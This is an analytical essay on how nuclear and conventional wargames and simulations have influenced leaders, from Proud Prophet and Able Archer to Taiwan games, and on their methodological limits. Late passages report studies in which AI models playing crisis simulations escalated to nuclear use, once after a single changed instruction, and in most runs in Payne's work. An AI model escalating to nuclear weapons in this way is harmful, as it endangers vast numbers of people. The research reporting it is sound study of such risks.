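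War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the online journal of the US Army War College, reconstructs how the game went. Soviet forces attacked Bonn with a biological agent, crossed into West Germany and used chemical weapons on NATO air bases. When the Soviet forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited number of low-yield nuclear shells. The Soviet side responded in kind, although American strategists had assumed it would stop and accept a ceasefire. Both sides then used larger weapons against ports and bridges, and later strategic weapons against military targets, which also damaged cities. They explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger followed NATO doctrine to its last stage and ordered an all-out nuclear attack.

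The political scientist Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game for its organisers, puts the toll at half a billion dead in the first exchanges and at least as many again from radiation and starvation. He also makes the strongest claims for the game's influence. In his account, Weinberger and Vessey abandoned several ideas at once, including launching missiles on warning and using nuclear weapons early, and the administration began to talk and think more carefully about nuclear war.

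Bracken and Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger, are valuable firsthand witnesses, but they are nearly the only ones. Censors removed most of the official report before its release, including the findings and their implications for real policy. The National Security Archive points out that nobody knows when Weinberger told Reagan about the game, or whether he did, so there is a gap in any claim that Proud Prophet changed the president's mind.

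Weinberger's later conduct is also hard to reconcile with a simple change of mind. The president finally acquired smaller nuclear options in the late 1980s because Weinberger had insisted on them. Watching limited strikes turn into a general war in a simulation might have made him lose interest in such strikes, but it might equally have convinced him that a president should never again have to choose between surrender and using the whole arsenal. Either conclusion would fit Bracken's account, in which Weinberger learned that the United States was badly unprepared for a crisis because it did not understand the dynamics.

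The game's most famous result also depended on the Americans who played the Soviet side. They used Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, and Schelling's team judged the outcomes. The Soviet side's refusal to stop was an informed guess about how Moscow would act. It was good evidence against a strategy that relied on Soviet leaders reading a limited strike as an invitation to negotiate, since even Americans in the same exercise did not read it that way. A surviving passage of the official report makes much the same point, that signals that seem clear to one side are hard for the other to understand, "even in a game".

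### Brezhnev's button, 1972

The Soviet General Staff ran three exercises in the early 1970s on the results of an American first strike. Leonid Brezhnev attended the last, in 1972, with the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, and the defence minister, Andrei Grechko. The main source is General Andrian Danilevich, who was there and whose testimony appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, a volume of interviews conducted for the Pentagon. The briefers told the leaders that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. The armed forces would shrink to a thousandth of their former strength, according to an account of the same interviews on The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents.

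The organisers had scheduled three launches of real missiles with dummy warheads. When they gave Brezhnev a button to press, he trembled and asked Grechko, "this is definitely an exercise?", the National Security Archive reports.

Danilevich's account of Brezhnev's fear is fairly believable, even though it comes from a single witness twenty years later, because he was standing close by and people tend to remember seeing a leader frightened. It is harder to establish that Brezhnev changed his mind. His government had been negotiating limits on nuclear weapons with the United States since 1969, and he could have been afraid to launch missiles without changing his view of what would happen after they landed.

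The staff never published the summary of the results because they judged it too damaging to morale and resolve. According to The Black Vault, the Soviets artificially reduced the destruction predicted by their later models, and continued to do so into the 1980s. If that is right, the few men in the room in 1972 had a more accurate picture of nuclear war than the officers who relied on the General Staff's models ten years later.

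The interviews contain another, less often mentioned case. Fidel Castro had been pressing for a harder Soviet line against the United States, including possible nuclear strikes. The General Staff explained to him what a Soviet strike on the United States would do to Cuba's environment, and Danilevich says this changed Castro's position considerably. This is one general's recollection, and it flatters the General Staff. But Danilevich is directly claiming that an estimate of the consequences for his own country moved a leader who had favoured escalation.

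### The Soviet computer and the war scare

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced that the agency's "main objective" was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* describes the text of the speech, among other documents. Soviet intelligence officers around the world began looking for signs of an attack. The operation was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian initials for a surprise nuclear missile attack.

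A computer model supported the search. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence for the White House, described it in a secret 1990 report. The program combined some 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors into a score for Soviet power, with the United States fixed at 100. Soviet officials considered a score of 60 or 70 reasonably safe. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to warn political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45.

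A falling score of this kind is dangerous because, as Fearon argued in his analysis of shifting power, a state that expects to be much weaker later has a motive to fight now. The score also looked more objective than it was, since the KGB chose the factors and their weights while it was looking for reasons to expect an attack. The model probably did not create the fear of an attack, because Andropov and his colleagues had plenty of other reasons to distrust the United States, but it could easily have kept that fear going. It is unclear how much attention the Politburo paid to the score, and the description of the model comes from American intelligence.

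The effects of a NATO exercise are better documented. In the command exercise Able Archer 83, NATO officers practised releasing nuclear weapons in a war that had begun with a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia. On 9 November 1983, in the simulated war, "Blue" (NATO) destroyed pre-selected targets in Eastern Europe as a signal. "Orange" (the Warsaw Pact) kept advancing, and two days later Blue launched a full attack. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Warsaw Pact forces reacted to the real preparations they could observe by flying more than 36 intelligence missions, moving nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would fire them, and grounding nearly all other aircraft for a week, probably to keep them ready for combat.

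The 1990 review concluded that there was "little doubt" the Soviets were genuinely worried, and that some forces were preparing to pre-empt or counterattack a strike launched under cover of the exercise. A 1984 American estimate had played down the danger. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff, said in a 1990 interview that he did not remember Able Archer and had felt no immediate threat of war. But he remembered the larger series of NATO exercises that included it as the most dangerous of all, and said he had believed at the time that the United States might start a war. Historians can therefore be fairly confident that Soviet officials were afraid in general, but less confident that they nearly acted on that fear during Able Archer.

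Among leaders, Able Archer most clearly influenced Reagan, who learned nothing from the simulated war itself but called the events "really scary" when officials told him how the Soviet side had responded. In his memoirs, he wrote that he had been surprised to learn in his first three years in office that many people at the top of the Soviet hierarchy were genuinely afraid of America. Records from the time suggest that he took a while to accept this. In March 1984, he went into a meeting with his ambassador to Moscow carrying a card with a question about whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether it was all "huffing and puffing" for propaganda.

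### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a simulation in *Science* of how smoke and dust from a nuclear war would affect the climate. In the simulation, soot from burning cities rose high into the atmosphere and blocked sunlight for weeks or months, and temperatures over land fell far below freezing even in summer. Soviet scientists obtained similar results with their own climate model. If the models were right, they affected whether a country could win in a way that casualty estimates did not, because an attacker could starve even if it destroyed every enemy missile on the ground and faced no retaliation.

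The main evidence that simulations influenced leaders comes from Mikhail Gorbachev's own statements. In a 2000 interview, he said that Russian and American models had shown nuclear war would be extremely destructive to all life on Earth, and that knowing this had been "a great stimulus" to act. Gorbachev was the decision-maker and volunteered this explanation himself, whereas Reagan is not known to have said the same about the Ivy League war game.

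He was also speaking some fifteen years after the event, when having believed this reflected well on him. Gorbachev had other pressing reasons to want fewer nuclear weapons, including the cost of the arms race to a failing economy and, from 1986, the Chernobyl accident. His 1985 declaration with Reagan that a nuclear war cannot be won repeated a sentence Reagan had spoken the year before the nuclear winter paper appeared. Soviet officials also found the theory useful in their propaganda against American missiles, so their public enthusiasm for it is weak evidence of what they privately believed.

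In a newspaper interview in February 1985, Reagan compared nuclear winter to the volcanic "year without a summer" of 1816. A few weeks later, his Defense Department told Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for its existing policies, including missile defence. The historian Lawrence Badash, in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), found little sign that the theory changed American policy. By 1986, other climate scientists using more detailed models were predicting much milder cooling, which gave sceptical officials another reason to wait.

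### Grading the cases

| Simulation | Leader | Likely effect | Evidence that the simulation caused it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1958 Net Evaluation report | Eisenhower | A war plan built on the expectation of prevailing | Fairly strong: he ordered the study that led to the plan |
| 1963 Net Evaluation report | Kennedy | Agreement that striking first was futile | Moderate: recorded at the time, but his advisers already thought so |
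| Ivy League 82 | Reagan | Perhaps a stronger dislike of nuclear weapons | Weak: one aide's memory, and no record of what he thought |
| Proud Prophet | Weinberger | Less trust in limited nuclear strikes | Moderate to weak: two insiders and a censored report |
| 1972 exercise | Brezhnev | Fear | Good for the fear, weak for any change in policy |
| VRYAN model | Soviet leaders | More fear of an American attack | Weak: their fear had many other sources |
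| Able Archer 83 | Reagan | Recognition that Soviet leaders were afraid | Fairly strong, but he learned it from their reaction |
| Nuclear winter models | Gorbachev | More urgency about disarmament | Moderate to weak: his own word, years later |

None of these leaders is known to have wanted a nuclear war and then dropped the idea after seeing a simulation, though Castro comes closest. For most of the others, the simulation made an existing belief more vivid or put numbers to it.

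The record probably overrepresents cases in which simulations made leaders more cautious. After the Cold War, those leaders and the people who had organised their briefings could tell such stories proudly, but people have little reason to recall that a simulation persuaded them they could win. Evidence of that confidence has to be sought in war plans and budgets, many of which are still classified. Even so, it appears in the plan that Eisenhower approved in 1960 and in Soviet models that showed less damage than the General Staff knew a war would cause.

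## When have leaders ignored, misused or been misled by wargames?

Nobody can check a simulated nuclear war against a real one, but officers have often gamed conventional wars that their countries later fought. In several well-known cases the players foresaw much of what went wrong, and their governments went ahead anyway. A correct forecast does little good unless it reaches someone who can act on it, believes it and has not already decided. The cases differ mainly in which of these conditions was not met.

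### Japan's forecast of defeat, 1941

Japan's government set up the Total War Research Institute in October 1940. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political*, a study of Japan's prewar strategy, describes it as a research organisation rather than an adviser to the government. In April 1941 the institute brought together promising young men from across Japan. They formed a mock cabinet and collected confidential information from the agencies they came from, according to MANTANWEB's *Ryuhei Matsuda plays Emperor Showa in NHK drama*, an article about a television drama on the episode.

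In a translated record of their exercise, *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War No. 1*, Japan is "Blue Country" and letters stand for the other states. In the turn for August 1941, the mock cabinet decided to delay a conciliatory proposal from A, apparently the United States, and to assure D, apparently the Soviet Union, that Japan would not attack as long as D kept to their treaty.

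The group concluded in late August that Japan would lose a war with the United States. The best-known account is Naoki Inose's *The Defeat in the Summer of Showa 16*, the book behind the drama, published four decades later. In Inose's telling, the young men expected early victories, then a long war in which Japan ran short of ships and oil, and finally a Soviet attack. When they presented this to the real cabinet, Hideki Tojo, the army minister, replied that it was only a desk exercise and that Japan had not expected to beat Russia in 1904 either.

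Tojo had a point about 1904, when Japan's own chief of staff had put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty. But his argument could be used to dismiss any forecast of defeat, so no simulation result could have refuted it.

Japan's senior leaders had heard much the same from their own staffs, so the popular story that a few brilliant young men saw what their elders could not is misleading. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a blog post on the road to Pearl Harbor, notes that the War Ministry and army intelligence had made similar estimates. The army had also recruited economists into a group known as the Akimaru Agency. Makino's Japanese-language paper on the agency's conclusions explains that a colonel ordered its creation after Soviet forces defeated Japan at Nomonhan in 1939. Its job was to find the weakest points in enemy economies and measure how long Japan's own could hold out. The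 government's own figures put American industrial output at 74 times Japan's, according to *A High-Stakes Gamble*, Kingston's review of Eri Hotta's book *Japan 1941*. *Planning for War*, an essay on the army's elite staff officers, begins with the puzzle of why they ignored these weaknesses after learning of them through their own research.

*The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States* (Kobayashi, 2025) uses prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, to explain why Japan's leaders chose to fight. The theory claims that people often gamble to escape a certain loss. Suppose that Japan would certainly lose 100 by accepting American terms, while war offers one chance in ten of losing nothing and nine chances in ten of losing 150. The average loss from war is 135, which is worse than accepting the terms, but a leader who could not bear the certain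 loss might still choose war.

Kobayashi may go too far in thinking that the decision is impossible to explain if Japan was a rational actor. Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, reportedly said the government had judged that Japan might perish whether it fought or not, and that a nation which perished without fighting lost its soul as well. A leader who believed this could rationally choose war, like the leader in the earlier example who expects an even worse war in five years. The mistake would then be about how bad peace would be, and a forecast of the war did little to correct that.

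Japan also had no one with clear authority to stop the move to war. In *Reflection by Prime Minister*, a statement from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan for the 80th anniversary of the war's end, Shigeru Ishiba recalled that the institute and the Akimaru Agency had both predicted defeat. He put much of the blame on a constitution that gave the prime minister no command over the other ministers and kept the armed forces outside civilian control. In Kingston's summary of Hotta's account, each leader waited for someone else to prevent the war. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, opposed it more openly than anyone else in the cabinet but still resigned himself to it.

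### The Sigma games on Vietnam

The American Sigma games are a good test of whether senior players carry more weight than the junior Japanese ones did. Those who played in the two 1964 games included members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council, State Department officials and the director of the CIA. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs played the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. Jacquelyn Schneider, who described the games on a Hoover Institution podcast in October 2024, said players this senior are very rare.

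President Johnson's administration was deciding whether to bomb North Vietnam and send more troops. The spring game ended with the United States stuck in a years-long war, with more than 500,000 soldiers in Southeast Asia and the Viet Cong undefeated. *Games Without Frontiers*, an article in the student magazine Harvard Political Review, adds that sustained bombing had little effect in the game and that the public turned against the war. The players met again in September, after Congress authorised the use of force, and reached a similar result. American troop numbers in Vietnam did pass 500,000 in 1968.

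Hardly anyone liked the spring result. Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, wanted heavy strategic bombing, and players on his side complained that the control team had underestimated its effects. Robert McNamara, still secretary of defense, preferred to increase the pressure gradually, and his supporters disliked the game because that approach had failed in it. Further games in 1965, 1966 and 1967 were just as discouraging.

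The results reached McNamara, but historians have found no evidence that anyone briefed Johnson on them, Schneider said. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, told the Harvard Political Review that Johnson got advice at informal Tuesday lunches, whereas the agency that ran the games reported through the Joint Chiefs. McNamara controlled what passed from the Chiefs to the White House, and according to the magazine, he meant to keep bad news from the president.

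Writers disagree about what the games were for. The Harvard Political Review presents the first 1964 game as the military's attempt to test a strategy it doubted. H. R. McMaster argued in *Dereliction of Duty* that McNamara used the games to make the Chiefs feel consulted while he decided without them. Both could be true, since officers may have taken the games seriously even if McNamara allowed them for his own reasons.

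Getting the report to Johnson might not have been enough. Memoranda from the time show that officials who knew the results distrusted the control team's guesses about bombing and public opinion. The guesses about voters made players especially angry. Their distrust was reasonable at the time, even though the guesses turned out to be right, because a control team can be right by luck.

Schneider's own explanation is that McNamara, and arguably Johnson, had already settled on a limited war. They wanted neither half a million troops nor a massive bombing campaign, and the game was one piece of information among many. She has found that games most influenced people who had not yet formed an opinion, including officials who played early in their careers. Her example is a set of games about a Berlin crisis that Thomas Schelling ran at Camp David. Members of the Kennedy administration reportedly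 thought back to these games during the real crisis, though much of the evidence is what Schelling and a colleague recalled decades later.

Like the Japanese forecast, the Sigma results covered only one option. They gave Johnson reasons to think that his policy would fail, but not that abandoning South Vietnam would hurt him less, and he faced an election that November.

### Changing the result

A sponsor who dislikes a result can sometimes change it. *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (Caffrey, 2000) describes how the Prussian army once had good protection against this. Helmuth von Moltke, its chief of staff, asked the most junior officer for a battle plan first, because nobody would contradict a general who had already spoken. When the officers played out the plan, he gave the invading side to the most senior general present. In the 1870s, German officers began replacing slow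 rules with the umpire's judgment. Games became quicker, but umpires no longer had rules to back them up when they told a superior officer he had lost.

Caffrey writes that in wargames Kaiser Wilhelm II announced the perfect plan before anyone else could speak, that everyone wanted to be on his team, and that his side always won. "Always" may be a slight exaggeration. In *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*, the historian Halstead complains that wargaming enthusiasts often write poor history, and points out that Caffrey misreported the outcome of a British game.

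The most famous modern case is Millennium Challenge 2002, which cost $250 million, took two years to prepare and involved more than 13,500 people. American forces (Blue) were to attack an unnamed Middle Eastern country. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the defenders (Red). According to the Harvard Political Review, he sent the order to attack as a signal from a minaret to avoid electronic eavesdropping. His forces then sank much of the invading fleet with missiles from low-flying aircraft and explosive-laden speedboats.

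The control team refloated the ships. It also forbade Red to fire on Blue's transport aircraft as they landed and gave Red's chemical weapons to Blue, although Red had hidden them successfully. Blue won the second time.

The organisers of Millennium Challenge had a good reason to refloat Blue's ships, although people often describe the episode as simple cheating. It was a field exercise as well as a wargame, and real troops were waiting to practise landings that could not go ahead if the fleet stayed sunk. This was a much weaker reason to stop Red from shooting, and it did not make Blue's eventual victory evidence that the American concept worked.

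The Harvard Political Review claims that the contrived victory gave Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, and other civilians a false sense of security before the invasion of Iraq, but it offers no evidence that they relied on the result. The invasion itself went quickly, and the disaster came in the occupation, which Millennium Challenge had not tested. In the 1990s General Anthony Zinni ran a less famous but more relevant game, Desert Crossing, in which officers and civilian experts tried to rebuild Iraq after an invasion and found it slow and very difficult. Schneider said the planners of the 2003 war made no use of it.

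She blames cases like Millennium Challenge on the way the Pentagon pays for games. An office that wants a new doctrine or a larger budget funds a game to justify it, and the designers know what result the office hopes to see. They can largely produce that result without cheating by choosing the scenario.

### Mistaking the scenario for a finding

A game can mislead even if nobody interferes with it. In 1905 Major General James Grierson had British officers play a game in which Britain sent an army to help Belgium against a German invasion. In Halstead's reconstruction of the scenario, French fortresses had stopped the Germans at the frontier, and Germany attacked through Belgium only after several months of war, with about seven corps. British troops needed at least three weeks to arrive. The game ended with British and Belgian troops attacking the German flank and capturing the town of Ciney.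 The director ruled that they could not have held the town, but the attack badly disrupted the German advance.

After the game, British officers tended to believe that they would have plenty of time before Germany entered Belgium, and that the invaders would stay mostly south of the river Meuse. The organisers had written both ideas into the scenario, so neither came from what the players did, but officers took years to abandon them. In 1914 Germany invaded Belgium at the start of the war, with a far larger force.

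The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* nevertheless credits the 1905 game with anticipating the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's scheme to sweep through Belgium. Halstead objects that the invasion of Belgium was a starting condition of the game, and that the scenario differed considerably from what happened in 1914. He also corrects the usual account of Alfred von Schlieffen's own games that year. Schlieffen was testing a plan for a war against France alone, so the games were little evidence of how it would work in a war on two fronts. One historian argues that Schlieffen left the French response he considered most dangerous out of his games.

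### How the US Navy changed its mind

Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College played the same war against Japan year after year. The first plan, which officers called the "steamroller", was for the fleet to steam straight across the Pacific and win one great battle while troops in the Philippines held out. It kept failing, according to the Harvard Political Review. The Japanese side sank American ships that were far from any repair yard and took Manila before help could arrive.

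These defects were clear by 1933, but the college went on testing the steamroller plan. By the mid-1930s the Navy had moved to a slower advance, and officers were giving more attention to aircraft carriers, amphibious landings and supply. Pauly attributes some of the delay to people with a stake in the old plan, such as Leonard Wood, who as governor-general of the Philippines did not want to tell Filipinos that the United States would not defend them.

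These games had two advantages over Sigma. The players were the Navy's future commanders, so they saw the results firsthand instead of hearing about them in a briefing. The games were also about how to fight Japan, and an admiral could accept a slower route across the Pacific without giving up a national goal. Johnson and the Japanese cabinet would have had to give up much more to act on the results of their games.

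Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had studied at the college and commanded the Pacific fleet in the war, later said that the games had foreseen everything except kamikaze attacks. That was an exaggeration, because Japanese skill at night fighting and the range of Japanese torpedoes surprised the Navy in 1942. The games were also not the only influence on the Navy, which tried out carriers at sea in the same years.

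### Taiwan

Like the naval games, the recent American games about a war with China have had their clearest effects on how to fight. In July 2021 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described a classified game from October 2020 in which an American concept for future war "failed miserably". The American side had counted on knowing more than its enemy, and it lost its communications networks almost at once. It had also massed its forces, as was its habit, which made them easy targets for long-range missiles. According to press reports, one of the scenarios was a battle over Taiwan. Hyten said the Joint Chiefs changed the concept as a result, so that forces would spread out and concentrate their fire from a distance.

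Hyten's account is strong testimony because he was a senior officer admitting that his own side's ideas had failed. But he was also promoting their replacement, and outsiders cannot examine the game.

In January 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the results of a wargame in which China invades Taiwan. Its team played the game 24 times under varying assumptions. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops. The defence depended on Taiwan's army holding on and on American forces using bases in Japan. CSIS recommended larger stocks of long-range anti-ship missiles.

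In the 1960s a small circle could decide who heard about a game, which was one of the obstacles that the Sigma results met. Open publication removes that obstacle, and Schneider thinks that today's leaders could hardly ignore the think-tank games, which newspapers and television cover widely. But most people may hear only a single line about them, such as a headline, quoted in the Harvard Political Review, that had the United States getting "its ass handed to it" in such games. Somebody can cite the losses in the CSIS report to argue for more missiles, or the victories to argue that the United States could defend Taiwan.

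Press accounts can also leave out what happened after a game. In December 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that American officers had run eight tabletop games to test plans for Ukraine's counteroffensive that year, and that Ukrainian officials thought the games had failed because war no longer worked that way. According to Halstead, wargamers replied that Ukraine had not adopted the plan the games produced. If so, the failed offensive is weak evidence of whether the plan was good.

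The CSIS games did not include the use of nuclear weapons, so "defeated the invasion" means a military victory in a war that stayed conventional. To judge whether the war was winnable in the strict sense, a president would also have to account for the risk of nuclear escalation and compare the result with the best available settlement. Chinese officials can read the report too, and may take it as a warning that an invasion would probably fail or as advice to keep American forces out of Japanese bases before invading.

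## What can a wargame or a computer simulation prove?

In 1964, while American officials were gaming the war in Vietnam, three researchers argued about whether such games had any value as research. They circulated drafts through the internal mail of the RAND Corporation, which studies policy for the US armed forces. Robert Levine doubted the games' value, and Thomas Schelling and William Jones answered him. Levine republished the exchange in 1991 as *Crisis games 27 years later* because he thought the issues were still relevant, according to A Horse of Peas' blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007).

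Levine thought games persuaded people of more than they showed. A game follows one of many possible scenarios. After playing it, people find that scenario more real than the ones they never explored, and what was only plausible begins to seem probable. Levine also complained of "ersatz history", because scenarios departed so far from real events, and "ersatz people", because the players differed from the leaders they were imitating. He warned that if a report stated a game's result in language that could pass for a policy conclusion, "there is a substantial chance that it will be so read". A Horse of Peas quotes the passage.

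Schelling answered that games do something no analyst can do alone. He defined a game as an exercise in which at least two groups decide separately, without knowing each other's plans. Such groups can misread a threat, miss a concession or fall for a bluff. An analyst who writes out both sides' moves always knows what each side means. Schelling compared this to a drawing with a face hidden in it. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find without showing the drawing to somebody else. In a 1987 essay he wrote more generally that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) is about this line.

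Jones defended the invented history. He argued that a designer could start from current news and add only future equipment, since many conflicts last. He expected the Arab-Israeli conflict to continue until 1970 and the Greek-Turkish dispute over Cyprus to persist, and he was right about both. He claimed only that he knew of no better procedure.

Levine and Schelling can both be right, because they were discussing different kinds of claim. One game is enough to show that something can happen. Proud Prophet showed that players could miss the signal in a limited nuclear strike, but not how often real Soviet leaders would have missed it. A game with credible adjudication can also expose a flaw in a plan, but it cannot show that the plan will work, because the next opponent may think of something else. In Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues' *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a report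 by a working group of experienced wargamers, John Hanley writes that games have historically been useful for exposing plans that were infeasible or incomplete against an intelligent adversary.

### How errors get in

The designer starts by choosing a scenario, which involves a compromise. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a three-way trade-off between how well researchers can analyse a game, how closely it resembles the real world and how engaging players find it. The designers of a large game about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems invented their countries because players tend to caricature real ones. But the invented countries lacked the history that leaders would bring to a real crisis.

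Small details of the scenario can decide the result. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with AI models as the players. The two states avoided war in the first version, and again when the designers gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. The designers then told Red that its objective was to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the result is no more than suggestive. But a reader who saw only the third version could easily have blamed the players for an escalation that a line in their instructions had caused.

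A simulation's result can also depend on who plays it. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists ran separate simulations of the Cold War. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). The two groups also played different games, so the rules, rather than the players' temperament, may have been responsible. According to *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), research by Emery found that computer assistance could make play more rational and also increase nuclear use. If so, a game played more rationally is not necessarily a safer guide for leaders.

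Games also give players a strong bias toward action that real crises do not, according to League and Dawson. Officials who have set aside a day for a game will not want to spend it waiting, whereas a president in a real crisis can wait for weeks and may prefer to. This bias probably makes games more violent than reality. But players also don't feel the fear or exhaustion of a real crisis, and nobody knows whether those would make them more or less likely to use force.

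The results of a wargame depend partly on the beliefs of whoever adjudicates it, meaning whoever decides the outcomes of players' moves. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's wargames in *Defense Analysis* (2023). An official told GAO that a research centre could not properly judge players' moves in one game because it did not know about certain underwater capabilities that were vital to the game. Written rules and tables make adjudication more consistent, but a wrong number in a table causes the same error each time it is used.

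Sponsors can influence all of these choices. Officials at one military command told GAO they suspected an aerospace contractor of using a game it ran to recommend systems it also sold. The Pentagon's own staff may have a motive to avoid embarrassing their superiors. These are officials' impressions from interviews, and GAO did not measure how often bias changed a result. Still, Downes-Martin and colleagues point out that wargaming has all three risk factors found in nearly every case of scientific fraud: the people involved think they already know the answer, they are under career pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce an individual experiment exactly. Their remedies include independent reviewers and a rule that sponsors may play the enemy but never their own side. They also advise designers to keep a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions so that the sponsor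 will accept the findings, but designers would find it hard to do this without making the bias worse.

Some errors come from physical effects that the designers left out. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden showed that American planners had for decades calculated nuclear damage mainly from blast and ignored fire, which they considered too hard to predict. The National Security Archive, citing Eden, calls fires a predictable feature of nuclear explosions that can do far more damage than blast. Summaries of the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's reports seldom mention fires, though the 1958 report described a hypothetical Soviet attack in which fires burned out 169,000 square miles of the United States, an area slightly larger than California.

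Leaving out fire damage can cause a large error. If fire destroys everything out to twice the distance that blast does, it destroys four times the area. Planners who count only blast will assign too many weapons to each target and underestimate what those weapons will do. They will also miss the soot from burning cities, which causes the cooling in nuclear winter simulations. Of the errors described here, this one most clearly makes a war look less destructive than it would be.

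### What the Pentagon does about it

Officials told GAO that wargames do not predict anything, that no single game should justify a major decision, and that games cannot show which weapons to buy or how many. Yet the Joint Chiefs' planning guidance says that wargames and experiments "provide evidentiary basis for investment decisions". The guidance is about combining the results of many games, so the two positions are compatible, but only if the games do not all share the same mistakes.

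To find out whether they do, someone would have to compare them, and the Pentagon makes this difficult. No office oversees all its games. The Pentagon has had a central repository since 2015, but most organisations do not have to contribute to it. Several officials who worked on wargames did not know it existed, and others thought it had been abandoned. The Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff store results in separate systems. A lack of advice is not the main problem, since GAO found ten guides to good wargaming in use across the department, with 13 principles in common.

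GAO made ten recommendations, and the Pentagon agreed with all of them. GAO now lists three as carried out, all on training and qualifications for wargamers in the Navy, Air Force and Space Force. The seven still open include creating a common approach to sharing data and assessing the risks of using outside contractors. As of December 2025, the Pentagon had given no update on either.

Even with good records, people could disagree about what a game meant. Becca Wasser, who led wargaming at the think tank Center for a New American Security, says in Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* that participants in the same game come away with different lessons.

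### What senior players did with nuclear weapons

Historians can do some of this comparison with old games. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses the records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, many with senior officials as players. The players generally declined to use nuclear weapons, and the records often include their reasons. They talked about deterrence, meaning fear of retaliation or escalation, in 12 games. In nine they said nuclear weapons would not be useful, and in eight they worried about their country's reputation. They raised ethics in only three games and the danger of setting a precedent in one.

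One of these games is better evidence than the rest because its designers tried to get the opposite result. They made small nuclear weapons as attractive and low-risk as they could, and the players still did not see how using them would deter further attacks. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, doubts that every case of restraint is equally informative. The online appendix to Pauly's article describes one scenario only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out, nobody would expect the players to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons debatable.

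The senior players Pauly studied were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. A simulation with inexperienced players could therefore exaggerate the danger of nuclear war. But senior players are not always restrained. In Proud Prophet, 11 years after the last game Pauly studied, the secretary of defense ordered an all-out nuclear attack, though he was following NATO doctrine to test it.

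John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, had taken part in Schelling's games not long before the Cuban missile crisis. Ludvik notes that during the crisis he remarked that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Levine might have agreed that the games were realistic and still objected, since his complaint was that games feel real enough for people to trust their results.

### What 20 runs can show

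Suppose analysts run a simulated crisis 20 times and nobody uses a nuclear weapon. They might conclude that the risk is close to zero. But if the true rate of nuclear use in that simulation were 10 per cent, they would still have a 12 per cent chance of seeing 20 peaceful runs. To find the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible, statisticians usually look for the rate p that would produce such a result only 5 per cent of the time:

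(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.14

So the true rate could be as high as about 14 per cent. At that rate, at least one of five such crises would more likely than not involve nuclear use.

High counts are also less precise than they look. According to League and Dawson, Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of his simulations with AI players. Nuclear use in 20 of 21 runs would give that percentage, and the conventional 95 per cent confidence interval for 20 in 21 runs from about 76 to 99.9 per cent. If the true rate were at the lower end, 21 runs would produce 20 or more with nuclear use only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were at the upper end, they would produce 20 or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. The data therefore support the claim that most runs go nuclear, but the share without nuclear use could plausibly be one in 50 or one in five.

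Few wargames with human players are run even 20 times with the same scenario. League and Dawson write that most of the games labelled analytic that they have reviewed do not adequately measure statistical significance or include enough comparison runs, mainly because players and money are scarce. AI players remove much of that constraint. If analysts saw no nuclear use in 1,000 independent runs, the highest plausible rate would be 0.3 per cent by the same calculation.

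### Why 1,000 runs may be worth five

That 0.3 per cent applies only to the simulation. Sampling error is the difference between the result of the runs analysts did and the result they would get from endless runs of the same simulation. Model error is the difference between the result of endless runs and what would happen in the world. Suppose a certain type of crisis would go nuclear 30 per cent of the time in reality, but only 5 per cent of the time in the simulation because the simulated enemy is unrealistically patient. Twenty runs might produce between zero and three cases of nuclear use. A thousand runs would produce about 50, and the analysts would become very confident in a rate that is one-sixth of the real one.

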